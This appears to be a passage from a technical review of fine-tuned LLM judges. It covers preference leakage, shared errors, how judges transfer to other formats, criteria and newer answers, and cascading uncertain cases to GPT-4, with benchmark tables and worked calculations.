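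GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. These copies, called "writers" below, were trained to write answers but not to judge them. The three large models judged the writers against one another on two sets of questions, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0. This table gives the win rates of two Mistral writers on AlpacaEval 2.0.

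| Judge | Writer trained on GPT-4o's answers | Writer trained on Gemini's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 36.8% | 63.2% |

Each judge prefers the writer trained on its own answers. The preference leakage score averages how far each writer's win rate from its related judge exceeds its mean win rate from both judges:

½ [ (55.1 − 45.95)/45.95 + (63.2 − 54.05)/54.05 ] = 18.4%.

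Averaged over both question sets, the scores were as follows.

| Pair of judges | Mistral-7B writers | Qwen-2.5-14B writers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The score measures disagreement between two judges, so it can't show which of them is biased. A score near zero doesn't prove both are fair, because they may share a bias. Li and colleagues had people label 100 of the questions and found the strongest bias in Gemini and the weakest in Llama.

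They also varied the relation between the judge and the source of the training text, using Mistral writers and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair.

| Relation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same instructions | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different instructions | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Much of the effect seems to come from style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep their content, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could not reliably tell which answers came from their related writers, although a small trained classifier identified the source of 82% of them. In a separate test on human-labelled pairs, telling the judge to be impartial didn't help. Estimating the judge's bias on similar held-out pairs and correcting for it worked best.

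A student judge may favor writers trained on its teacher's answers. Li and colleagues include this case in their definition of inheritance, but they did not test it. In their inheritance experiment, they trained one Mistral model on a large model's answers, trained a second Mistral on text written by the first, and had the large model judge the second. The experiment shows that a style the large model prefers can survive two rounds of training, but not that a student judge learns the same preference.

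Whether the student learns the teacher's preference for its own style should depend on the training pairs. If the teacher favours that style in both orders, the swap filter keeps those labels, but the student can learn the preference only from pairs in which one answer has more of the style than the other. PandaLM's pairs offer few such contrasts because its five generators all learned from the same Alpaca data. JudgeLM's pairs offer more because Zhu and colleagues mixed reference answers in with the generators' answers, some of them from a collection written by GPT-4. JudgeLM is therefore more likely than PandaLM to favour models trained on its teacher's output, though nobody has measured this for either judge.

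Preference labels may also pass on less of a model's style than its writing does. When Li and colleagues used DPO to train writers on a large model's verdicts about other models' answers, the leakage score was 5.2%, against 23.6% when they trained writers on the large model's own answers. This experiment didn't train judges. A direct test would train one student judge on GPT-4o's verdicts and another on Gemini's, have both compare the two kinds of writer, and check the results against human labels.

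### Inherited values and shared errors

Labels can pass on preferences unrelated to the task. Liu and colleagues trained pairs of Llama-3.1-8B teachers to lean towards opposite groups of survey respondents, divided by party, education or religion. The teachers then answered 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary test sets, covering common sense, general knowledge and school maths. Students from three model families were trained only on those answers. On the survey questions, students of opposite teachers leaned in their teachers' directions. The gap appeared for all three students and all three test sets, including the common-sense set, where each answer is only an option number.

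None of the models in this experiment was a judge. But a preference label is also an option number, so a student judge might pick up its teacher's values from verdicts on unrelated questions. The teachers in the experiment were deliberately given strong leanings, and the effect of an ordinary teacher may be much smaller. Checking individual labels for errors would probably not reveal this transfer of values, because no single answer to a maths question contains an opinion.

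*A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, by Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), looks for dependence between models in the questions they both get wrong. Two models will often fail together on hard questions even if they are unrelated, so the framework's main index counts only the excess:

(1/T) Σ aₜ (YᵢₜYⱼₜ − pᵢₜpⱼₜ).

Here T is the number of questions, Yᵢₜ is 1 if model i fails question t and 0 otherwise, and pᵢₜ is its expected failure rate on a question of that difficulty. The weight aₜ is the share of other models that answered question t correctly, so shared failures on easy questions count most. A second index measures how often two models choose the same wrong option.

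Kuai and colleagues applied both indices to 18 models and used three of them as judges, all general models given a judging prompt rather than distilled judges. The more errors a judge shared with another model, the less reliable its approval of that model's answers tended to be. The rank correlations for the two indices were 0.51 and 0.52 on multiple-choice questions, and 0.44 and 0.46 on maths problems.

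Part of this association may have a simpler cause. Reliability is measured as the share of approved answers that are correct, which falls for weaker models even if the judge treats every model alike. Suppose a judge approves 95% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. If 90% of a model's answers are correct, 97% of those the judge approves will be correct, but if only 60% are correct, that share falls to 83%. If weaker models also share more errors with the judge, the two measures will be correlated even without favouritism. In a panel of three judges, majority voting was 84.7% accurate. Weighting the judges by their accuracy raised this to 88.1%, and also adjusting for dependence raised it only to 88.2%.

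How2Judge was distilled from GPT-5, and their errors can be compared in the same way. On the 200 labelled procedures, GPT-5 disagreed with the human majority 34 times, and How2Judge also disagreed in 27 of those cases (79%). If their errors were independent, only about seven would overlap. The overlap was this large even though Chang and colleagues had removed the labels on which GPT-5 contradicted itself. Some of it may come from procedures that any judge would find hard, or from mistakes by the human majority. Verdicts from several unrelated judges on the same 200 procedures would show how much of the overlap How2Judge learned from GPT-5.

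## Transfer to other judging formats and criteria

A developer who has trained a judge to compare pairs of answers may later want it to grade single answers, follow a longer conversation, or look for one kind of fault, such as a false statement. Huang and colleagues tested whether student judges can do this without more training. They ran the released versions of PandaLM, JudgeLM, Auto-J and Prometheus on one another's test sets, changing each judge's prompt only as much as the new task required.

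### Four judges on one another's tests

In the first three tests in the table, the judge gives a verdict on a pair, and the scores are the share of verdicts that match the labels. In Prometheus's test, the judge gives a grade under a rubric that is new to it, and the scores are correlations between its grades and the labels.

| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test |
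|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Source of the labels* | *GPT-4* | *People* | *People* | *GPT-4's target scores* |
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.38 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.39 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.59 |
| Prometheus-13B, both answers in one prompt | 24.6% | 29.0% | 16.2% | – |
| Prometheus-13B, one answer at a time | 54.2% | 45.3% | 47.8% | 0.87 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% | 64.4% | 42.7% | 0.56 |
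| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.2% | 76.0% | 57.0% | 0.74 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.74 |

Some of these tests are harder than others, so a judge's gap to GPT-4 on the same test is a better measure of transfer than the change in its own score. JudgeLM-7B is 2 points behind GPT-4 on its own test, 8 behind on PandaLM's and 12 behind on Auto-J's. PandaLM-7B is 7 points behind on its own test and 17 or 18 behind on the other two. Auto-J stays within 7 points of GPT-4 on all three, and it beats PandaLM-7B on PandaLM's own test. A student therefore falls further behind GPT-4 when it moves to another pairwise test, but how much further varies a lot between judges.

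Performance drops much more when the judging format changes. JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained only to compare answers, and the grades they give to single answers correlate with the labels at less than 0.4. Auto-J, whose training data covered both formats, reaches 0.59, slightly above GPT-3.5. Auto-J may also have had better labels. Huang and colleagues list its training annotations as human, while *Self-Judge* describes it as distilled from GPT-4. Both could be right if people picked the winners and GPT-4 wrote the critiques.

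Prometheus was trained only to grade single answers. When given both answers in one prompt, it matched 16% to 29% of the labels, fewer than random guessing among three verdicts would match. When Huang and colleagues had it grade each answer separately and compared the grades, its score on Auto-J's test rose from 16.2% to 47.8%, above both JudgeLM and PandaLM, so much of the poor result came from the unfamiliar prompt layout. Grading on a five-point scale also produces many equal grades, which count as ties, and these are uncommon in PandaLM's test.

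They also ran the judges on MT-Bench, which has two-turn conversations and human labels. The four students matched 48.7% to 55.2% of the labels, while GPT-4 matched 66.9%. Length could explain part of the gap, because Wang and colleagues had cut PandaLM's training inputs at 1,024 tokens and two conversations can easily exceed that. Ties probably explain more. In *Learning to Align Multi-Faceted Evaluation*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2025) left out the pairs that people had called ties, and PandaLM-7B got 74.0% on MT-Bench, less than 5 points behind GPT-4o. JudgeLM-7B got only 64.6%, so ties don't explain the whole gap for every student.

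### What a score far below chance reveals

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers, to catch judges that reward polish. In each pair, one answer follows the instruction and the other does not. In Neighbor, the largest of the four adversarial subsets, each instruction is matched with a similar one from the same collection. The right answer is a weak model's reply to the first instruction, and the wrong answer is a better-written reply to the second. In an invented example, the instruction asks for three ways to clean with vinegar, and the wrong answer is an elegant paragraph on cooking with it. The right answers are objective enough that expert annotators agreed on 95% of a sample of the adversarial pairs.

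| Subset | Pairs | PandaLM-7B | JudgeLM-7B | Auto-J-13B | Prometheus-7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 100 | 59.0% | 62.0% | 70.0% | 53.0% | 93.5% |
| Neighbor | 134 | 16.5% | 23.1% | 20.9% | 22.4% | 64.2% |
| GPTInst | 92 | 21.7% | 26.1% | 21.7% | 17.4% | 76.6% |
| GPTOut | 47 | 42.6% | 46.8% | 46.8% | 27.7% | 76.6% |
| Manual | 46 | 26.1% | 28.3% | 23.9% | 32.6% | 75.0% |

PandaLM-7B judged about 22 of the 134 Neighbor pairs correctly. Random guessing would get about 50% right, and would do as badly as PandaLM less than once in a trillion attempts. PandaLM can evidently tell the two answers apart, because reversing all its verdicts would give a fairly good judge. It has learned to detect something that usually accompanies good answers, probably fluency or detail, but in these pairs the wrong answer has more of it. Neither more training on the same kind of data nor averaging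 over more verdicts would fix this.

Ties make PandaLM-7B's score on Neighbor harder to interpret, because LLMBar has no tied pairs and a judge that calls a tie is always wrong. PandaLM-7B called ties on 30% of the pairs in its own test. If it called them at the same rate on Neighbor, it was right on about 24% of the pairs where it picked a winner, still far below the 50% expected from guessing. Position bias does not explain the low score either. When Xu and colleagues repeated the test in both orders, PandaLM got 14.9% on Neighbor, and its verdict stayed the same on 82.5% of pairs across the four adversarial subsets.

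For Prometheus, however, ties may explain nearly all of the below-chance score. Zeng and colleagues had the 13B version grade one answer at a time and gave half credit when the two grades were equal. It scored 45.5% on Neighbor, close to chance, with equal grades on 40% of the pairs. Without the half credit it would have scored about 25%, close to the 22.4% in the table. So Prometheus mostly failed to separate the two answers, rather than preferring the wrong one. With a reference answer written by GPT-4, its average on the adversarial subsets rose to 59.7%.

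Distillation may not be the cause of these low scores, because two general models did about as badly. Zeng and colleagues had filtered most of the adversarial pairs with judges based on ChatGPT, discarding any pair that a majority of the verdicts got right. ChatGPT, which ran a version of GPT-3.5, PandaLM's teacher, got 19.4% on Neighbor. LLaMA-2-70B, which played no part in the filtering and has no special training as a judge, got 24.6%. PandaLM may have inherited its preference from its teacher, but JudgeLM can't have simply inherited it from GPT-4, which got 64.2%. A more likely cause is that JudgeLM's training pairs seldom included a polished answer to the wrong question, so a student could predict GPT-4's labels well without checking whether each answer addressed the question.

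Human labels helped but didn't remove the problem. Zeng and colleagues also tested two reward models from one project. The one trained on labels from language models scored 17.9% on Neighbor, and the one trained on labels from people scored 38.1%, which is still below chance.

The results on the Natural subset should worry a developer more, because its pairs come from ordinary preference data with no adversarial filtering, though Zeng and colleagues edited or dropped pairs without a clear winner. ChatGPT scored 81.5% on this subset, and the four students scored 53% to 70%. With 100 pairs the margin of error is about ten points, and some of the students' errors may be ties, but PandaLM and JudgeLM are about 20 points behind a model that was weak by the standards of 2023.

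GPT-4's lead may be larger than Huang and colleagues' table shows. Its five scores there match those Zeng and colleagues published for an older version of GPT-4 with their plainest prompt. When the prompt gave GPT-4 rules and had it write its own criteria and a reference answer before judging, its average on the adversarial subsets rose from 73.1% to 82.8%.

### Factuality, toxicity and safety

Huang and colleagues tested whether student judges of general quality could also judge one aspect of an answer, using HaluEval for factual accuracy, ToxicChat for toxicity and SALAD-Bench for safety. Their prompts named the aspect. On HaluEval and ToxicChat, the students graded single answers, and the researchers searched for the cut-off grade that gave the best result, which favours the students.

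| Test | Auto-J-13B | Prometheus-7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, question answering | 58.3% | 47.9% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| HaluEval, summaries | 53.1% | 44.5% | 62.6% | 72.0% |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 63.1% | 51.0% | 72.1% | 84.5% |
| ToxicChat | 87.4% | 77.1% | 95.1% | 94.5% |
| SALAD-Bench (pairs) | 86.9% | – | 95.5% | 98.8% |

On SALAD-Bench, JudgeLM-7B scored 82.5% and PandaLM-7B scored 57.0%. Prometheus's results are the most disappointing, because it had trained on thousands of rubrics and still did no better than guessing on factual accuracy. Missing knowledge may be part of the reason, since a 7B model can't spot a false date if it never learned the correct one, and even GPT-3.5 did poorly on the question-answering part.

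Huang and colleagues reran Auto-J and Prometheus with their original, general prompts to test whether the students used the new instructions. On HaluEval the scores changed by no more than about two points, and most went up. They concluded that both models had lost the ability to understand instructions. That conclusion fits Prometheus but not Auto-J on SALAD-Bench, where the safety prompt raised Auto-J's score from 71.8% to 86.9%. Auto-J evidently responded to that instruction, perhaps because choosing the safer of two answers is close to tasks it had learned.

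### Examples and reasoning in the prompt

Users can often improve a general model's answers by putting solved examples in its prompt or asking it to reason first. Huang and colleagues tried both methods on the student judges and got the following results on PandaLM's test.

| Judge | Usual prompt | Reasoning first | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 68.2% | 68.0% | 41.1% |
| PandaLM-7B | 69.0% | 68.0% | 69.0% |
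| Auto-J-13B | 72.2% | – | 68.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.4% | 70.0% | 70.7% |
| GPT-4 | 75.8% | 77.1% | 64.9% |

When prompted to reason, JudgeLM and PandaLM still gave their verdicts in the usual form, without reasoning. The middle column therefore doesn't show whether reasoning would have helped them. Adding examples had no effect on PandaLM's score but lowered JudgeLM's by 27 points, possibly because the inputs became too long or too unlike JudgeLM's training data.

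By contrast, the paper reports large gains for the proprietary models from both methods, but its figures are mixed. Adding examples lowered GPT-4's score by almost 11 points here and GPT-3.5's by three points on JudgeLM's test. The clearer difference is that a user can change how GPT-4 judges, for better or worse, but has much less control over a student judge.

### Is a student judge only a classifier?

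Huang and colleagues argue from these results that fine-tuning on one task turns a language model into a task-specific classifier, overfitted to its training data. Any judge that returns one of three labels is trivially a classifier, so their substantive claim is that the student has learned features specific to its training data and lost the base model's general abilities.

They support it with an experiment. On each of the four judges' training sets they trained three students:

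- Vicuna-7B writing its verdict as text;
- Vicuna-7B with a classification head, or a regression head for grades;
- the much smaller DeBERTa, also with such a head.

The three models scored 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3% on JudgeLM's test and were within two points of one another on PandaLM's. The argument is that if a small classifier does as well as a large generator, the generator's wider abilities contribute almost nothing. But on Auto-J's test the small classifier, DeBERTa, scored 31.7% against the generator's 47.6%, probably because it can read only 512 tokens and many of the test items are longer. On PandaLM's test, its F1 was 9 points lower than the generator's despite equal accuracy, so it must have neglected one of the labels.

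Equal scores don't prove that the students learned the same thing. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues trained JudgeLM-7B in three ways: on scores alone, on GPT-4's explanations followed by the scores, and on new explanations followed by the scores. To get the new explanations, they gave the scores to o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model, and had it write reasoning that led to them.

| Training output | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | SALAD-Bench |
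|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores alone | 82.7% | 72.7% | 44.3% | 85.6% |
| GPT-4's explanation first | 82.3% | 70.8% | 41.5% | 75.2% |
| o1-preview's explanation first | 78.0% | 66.5% | 37.9% | 72.4% |

The first two students differ by half a point on JudgeLM's in-distribution test but by more than 10 points on SALAD-Bench, so a developer who used only JudgeLM's test would have judged them about equally good.

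*Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports a similar result with a newer base model. Its students were copies of Gemma-2B, some trained on GPT-4's labels and others on labels from short judging programs. The two kinds were competitive on held-out data from the training sources. On a set of trick questions, the program-trained students scored 8.7 points higher when both kinds were trained on JudgeLM's pairs, and 2.2 points higher when both were trained on Prometheus's. The GPT-4-trained students did better on ordinary chat and reasoning. Huang and colleagues' preprint also includes a DeBERTa student that scored 42.4% on LLMBar's GPTInst subset, where the larger judges scored 17% to 26%. It is unclear what data that student was trained on, and the published paper omits it from the results.

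The three students' verdicts also agree more with one another than with GPT-4's, which further supports the argument. On JudgeLM's test, the F1 between any two students' verdicts is 83% to 85%, while the F1 between a student's verdicts and GPT-4's is 64% or 65%. The pattern is the same on Prometheus's test.

But accurate students of a noisy teacher would also show this pattern. In the earlier example, where the teacher errs at random on 18% of pairs, two students that judged perfectly would always agree with each other and would agree with the teacher 82% of the time. The real figures are at least compatible with this. The students' F1 against the test's GPT-4 labels is 68% to 72%, so they also resemble one another more than they resemble the labels they learned to predict. A later version of GPT-4 reaches only 73% against the same labels.

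The students also have more in common than their labels. They trained on the same pairs, they probably call ties about equally often, and they agree on easy pairs because they are all correct. Huang and colleagues did not isolate the effect of the labels. To do that, they would have had to train the same model on the same pairs twice, with labels from a different teacher each time, and measure how much of the resemblance disappeared.

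The best evidence that fine-tuning made these four judges inflexible is that they hardly respond to new instructions. This evidence needs a comparison with the models before fine-tuning, which may already have lacked that ability. PandaLM's base, LLaMA-7B, had not been trained to follow instructions. Vicuna-13B had some of this training, but it usually failed to give a pair of scores before it was trained as a judge. The results therefore show that the four judges were inflexible, but not how much of that came from fine-tuning.

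### JudgeLM's own tests on other formats

By contrast, Zhu and colleagues report in an appendix that JudgeLM generalises to many other formats. The evidence is uneven and depends a good deal on where the labels came from.

| Task | Result | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Grading a single answer | Examples only | None |
| Chatting about its verdicts | Examples only | None |
| Ranking three answers at once | Same ranking as from pairs in 93.5% of cases | JudgeLM's own pairwise verdicts |
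| Using a reference hidden in a 400-word passage | 85.6% agreement, down from 89.3% | GPT-4 |
| Judging answers about images | 91.7% agreement | People |
| Spotting toxic messages (ToxicChat) | 89.7% accuracy | The benchmark |
| Choosing the better answer (RewardBench) | 78.5% average over four areas | People checked every pair |

JudgeLM grades a single answer by comparing it with a reference answer. The prompt puts the reference first, states that it earned a 10, and leaves JudgeLM to score the second answer. This is a sensible method when a reference exists. Huang and colleagues did not use it and just asked JudgeLM for one score, so the correlation of 0.38 may understate what JudgeLM can do with a good reference.

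Zhu and colleagues use "multi-turn" for JudgeLM's ability to answer follow-up questions about a verdict, whereas MT-Bench requires a judge to assess other models' conversations. Their examples are some evidence against the claim that JudgeLM has lost its general abilities, but they printed only a few and did not measure how often such chats go well.

The test on images has human labels, but JudgeLM is not given the images. It receives the question, the correct answer in words and an answer from LLaVA, the only model whose answers were used, and judges whether the two answers mean the same. The result is good evidence that JudgeLM can match an answer to a reference, but it doesn't measure how well JudgeLM judges images.

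On ToxicChat, JudgeLM-33B was slightly more accurate than GPT-4, which scored 88.1% against the same labels. Accuracy overstates how well both models detect toxic messages. The published precision and recall imply that about 13% of the messages are toxic, so a filter that let everything through would score 87%. JudgeLM missed 38% of the toxic messages, and GPT-4 missed 27%.

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), the broadest of these tests, contains pairs of answers in which a person has verified that one is better. The pairs include correct and faulty code, and refusals of dangerous requests. Zhu and colleagues report that JudgeLM-7B scored 92.2% on ordinary chat, 83.2% on safety, 82.3% on reasoning and 56.1% on the Chat Hard section. GPT-3.5 averaged 64.5%. These are strong results for a judge trained to compare everyday answers.

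The figure for Chat Hard is difficult to believe, though. That section consists of the 419 LLMBar pairs and 37 others. By Huang and colleagues' figures, JudgeLM-7B got 152 of the LLMBar pairs right, so even if it got all 37 others right, it would have scored only about 41%. A score of 56.1% would require 67 more correct pairs. Half credit for ties could close the gap if JudgeLM declared at least 134 ties. When Xu and colleagues reran the adversarial subsets, JudgeLM-7B scored 21% to 42%, close to Huang and colleagues' results, so the lower figures are better supported.

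RewardBench is also easy by later standards. Models score about 20 points lower on its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025).

### Sending uncertain cases to a larger model

A student judge that fails on unfamiliar cases could still save money if there were a way to identify those cases. Huang and colleagues' preprint proposes CascadedEval, in which the student judges every case and GPT-4 rejudges those on which the student was least confident. The published paper omits the method and says that its authors had no time to present a solution.

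The measure of confidence starts from entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. For a judgment y of T tokens on an input x, the average entropy is

SE(y | x, θ) = −(1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ p(yₜ = v) log p(yₜ = v),

where θ stands for the model's parameters and v runs over its whole vocabulary. If a token has two possible values with probabilities of 0.5 each, it contributes 0.69. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, it contributes 0.06.

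Low entropy can have an uninteresting cause, because some text is easy for any language model to predict. The second step therefore subtracts the entropy of the base model, from before fine-tuning, on the same text:

SE-Cali = SE(judge) − SE(base).

Suppose the judge's entropy is 0.1 on two cases, and the base model's is 1.5 on the first and 0.2 on the second. Subtracting the base model's entropy from the judge's gives −1.4 and −0.1. Fine-tuning made the judge much more confident on the first case, which suggests that the case resembles the training data. A lower value therefore means more confidence under the formula as printed. But the preprint treats high values as confident and reports that the judge is more accurate on those cases, so its experiments presumably used the opposite sign.

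They sent GPT-4 the half of each test on which the small judge was least confident. The third column below shows the accuracy expected from sending a random half, which is the midpoint between the two judges' accuracies.

| Test | JudgeLM-7B alone | Random half to GPT-4 | CascadedEval | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALAD-Bench | 82.8% | 90.8% | 96.4% | 98.8% |
| JudgeLM's test | 82.4% | 83.3% | 84.5% | 84.2% |
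| PandaLM's test | 68.2% | 72.0% | 75.1% | 75.8% |
| Auto-J's test | 45.3% | 51.1% | 54.1% | 56.9% |
| Average | 69.7% | 74.3% | 77.5% | 78.9% |

CascadedEval closes 85% of the gap to GPT-4 by sending it half the cases, whereas choosing that half at random would close 50%. The confidence measure is worth about three points on average, and the rest of the gain comes from using GPT-4. Results for Auto-J are nearly the same. Subtracting the base model's entropy contributed little. For JudgeLM, the half selected by plain entropy was about as accurate as the half selected by the corrected measure, and skipping the correction avoids running a second model on every case.

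The method can catch only errors that the student is unsure about. On LLMBar's adversarial pairs, PandaLM made the same mistakes in both orders, and if it was also confident about them, the cascade would keep them. Huang and colleagues did not test the method on these pairs. Sending on a fixed half of the cases is also a crude rule, because the student would still judge half of a batch that was entirely unfamiliar. A fixed confidence threshold would avoid this, but setting it would require labelled cases.

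### Newer base models

All four judges are built on LLaMA or LLaMA 2, and three of them learned a single format. Small models have improved so much since then that some of the comparison is out of date. In Xu and colleagues' tests, which exclude ties, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.5% over five test sets without any training as a judge, compared with 67.5% for Auto-J, 62.2% for JudgeLM-7B and 61.6% for PandaLM-7B. Most of Qwen's lead over Auto-J comes from LLMBar, where Qwen scored 52.6% and Auto-J 27.8%. The two average about the same on the other four sets.

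Fine-tuning a newer model can also improve its results on LLMBar. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to write criteria and analyses for each pair, and a second, untrained copy used the analyses to give the verdict. This raised the score on LLMBar's Neighbor subset from 47.0% to 72.4%, although neither copy had trained on LLMBar. Because the untrained copy gave the verdict, the experiment doesn't show that a single fine-tuned judge would transfer as well.

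*FairJudge* (2026) describes judges with two to eight billion parameters that match or beat earlier student judges on three benchmarks, including PandaLM's human-labelled test. It takes this as a sign that training designed for judging does generalise. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), in contrast, concludes that specialised judges are too limited for general use. Prometheus 2, the successor to Prometheus, was the only specialised judge it found flexible enough about custom criteria to include, and testing it did not change that conclusion.

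The divide between formats also persists with a newer base model. *Deploying Tiny LVLM Judges for Real-World Evaluation of Chart Models* (2025) fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter model to judge answers about charts. The model became much better at comparing pairs of answers on every dataset, but its grades for single answers clearly improved on only one. The paper suggests this may be because the training scores came from Gemini 1.5 Pro and the test scores came from other models. The student's ranking of the answers still correlated positively with the larger models' rankings, so its grades may have been on a different scale rather than wrong.

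*Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) trains a separate add-on to Qwen3-8B for each of six yes-or-no criteria and uses the judge only on single answers. It turns some of the training items into pairs, because a direct comparison can show the student more clearly what the criterion requires. The paper also warns that training on this second format can make the model worse at judging single answers.

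## Transfer to new questions and to answers from stronger models

A judge's input can change even when its format and criterion stay the same. The distribution of inputs to a pairwise judge is

X = Q × R × R,

where Q is the distribution of questions and R is the distribution of answers, which appears twice because the judge reads two of them. Because developers keep releasing better models, R can change quickly even if everyone keeps asking the same questions. Qwen2-7B, released in June 2024, solved 24% of one set of olympiad-style maths problems at the first attempt. Qwen2.5-7B, released that September, solved 42%.

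Wang and colleagues ran a small test of PandaLM on answers from newer LLaMA models, but had no retrained judge for comparison. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026; preprint 2025) makes that comparison and separately tests the effect of new questions.

### Weak and strong generators

The main test uses DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 olympiad-style maths problems with an answer key. Nine open models, released between June 2024 and March 2025, answered each problem 20 times. Four of them solved 17% to 26% of problems per attempt, and the other five solved 42% to 50%. Any cut-off between 26% and 42% would therefore give the same division into weak and strong generators.

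The correct and incorrect answers in each pair come from the same generator, so a judge can't succeed by recognising which model is usually better. The weak and strong sets cover the same questions. The nine judges in the earlier comparison of DPO with ordinary fine-tuning were trained on weak answers. Singh and colleagues also trained the same nine combinations of base model and recipe (fine-tuning, DPO, or both losses together) on strong answers, for a total of 18 judges. No judge was trained on answers from its own base model.

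The score is again consistent accuracy, the share of pairs on which the judge picks the right answer in both orders. If a judge is right 74% of the time in each order, and the two results are independent, its consistent accuracy is 0.74², or about 55%.

### Five measures, worked through

A(t, e) is the consistent accuracy of a judge trained on answers of type t and tested on answers of type e. The last column shows the calculation of each measure for Ministral-8B trained with both losses.

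| Measure | Definition | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| FutureProof: change when an old judge meets newer answers | A(weak, strong) − A(weak, weak) | 53.26 − 56.72 = −3.46 |
| RefreshAdvantage: gain on newer answers from retraining | A(strong, strong) − A(weak, strong) | 60.86 − 53.26 = +7.60 |
| BackCompatibility: change on older answers when a retrained judge replaces the old one | A(strong, weak) − A(weak, weak) | 58.82 − 56.72 = +2.10 |
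| CompatibilityShift: change when a retrained judge goes back to older answers | A(strong, weak) − A(strong, strong) | 58.82 − 60.86 = −2.04 |
| QuestionGen: change from training questions to unseen ones | A(unseen questions) − A(training questions, new answers) | 56.72 − 61.39 = −4.67 |

The last row is for the judge trained on weak answers. All the other rows use unseen questions. In this case, retraining improves accuracy a good deal on the newer answers and slightly on the older ones.

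The first four measures came out as follows for all nine combinations, in percentage points.

| Base model | Recipe | FutureProof | RefreshAdvantage | BackCompatibility | CompatibilityShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuning | −4.1 | 0.3 | −1.9 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | −5.5 | 7.0 | 0.2 | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Both | −3.2 | 4.0 | −0.9 | −1.7 |
| Ministral-8B | Fine-tuning | −4.0 | 2.0 | −3.3 | −1.3 |
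| Ministral-8B | DPO | −1.6 | 4.3 | 0.7 | −2.0 |
| Ministral-8B | Both | −3.5 | 7.6 | 2.1 | −2.0 |
| Mistral-24B | Fine-tuning | −0.9 | 1.1 | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| Mistral-24B | DPO | −3.2 | 4.4 | −2.3 | −3.4 |
| Mistral-24B | Both | −6.2 | 5.9 | −2.9 | −2.6 |

Every judge trained on answers from weaker models was less accurate on answers from stronger ones, and retraining on the stronger models' answers raised accuracy every time. Each test set has 2,500 pairs, so the margin of error is about two points on a single accuracy and nearly three on the difference between two test sets, and the smallest changes could be noise. Retraining gained at most 2.0 points with ordinary fine-tuning, but 4.0 to 7.6 points when training included DPO.

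The paper's accuracy table shows the 7.6-point gain for Ministral-8B trained with both losses, but the text attributes it to Mistral-24B trained with DPO and concludes that larger judges benefit more from new data. With DPO alone, the two 8B judges gained 7.0 and 4.3 points and the 24B judge gained 4.4, so there is no clear trend with size.

Transfer back to older, weaker answers was easier. On these, the retrained judges were at most 3.3 points worse than judges trained on such answers, and in three of the nine cases they were better. The retrained judge is usually the better choice for a developer who can keep only one.

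### Failed transfer or harder pairs?

Pairs of strong answers might be harder for any judge, so a lower score on them doesn't prove that the judge failed to transfer what it learned. Comparison with models not trained as judges helps separate the two explanations. The next table averages the accuracies over base models and recipes. It includes a second test on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in 14 fields including law and philosophy. Singh and colleagues trained only Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B for this test.

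| | Maths, weak answers | Maths, strong answers | MMLU-Pro, weak answers | MMLU-Pro, strong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.1% | 31.6% | 32.3% | 31.0% |
| Trained on weak answers | 54.5% | 50.9% | 45.8% | 44.8% |
| Trained on strong answers | 53.4% | 55.0% | 46.5% | 47.5% |

On maths, the untrained models scored 3.5 points lower on strong answers than on weak ones, and the judges trained on weak answers scored 3.6 points lower. Training on weak answers raised accuracy by about 19 points on both kinds, so on average the whole gain carried over. For individual judges, the gain on strong answers ranged from 3.5 points smaller to 3.1 points larger than the gain on weak ones. A negative FutureProof score alone is therefore poor evidence of failed transfer.

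On the same strong pairs, the judges retrained on strong answers scored 4.1 points higher than the judges trained on weak answers, so the latter missed some errors that a judge of the same size could learn to catch. Training on weak answers gave about five sixths of the improvement that training on strong answers gave, on both maths and MMLU-Pro.

Some of the retrained judges' lead may come from generally better training data. On MMLU-Pro, they were also 0.7 points better on weak answers, so training on strong answers seems to have improved their judging of both kinds. On maths, they were 1.1 points worse on weak answers, which is better evidence that matching the training answers to the test answers helps.

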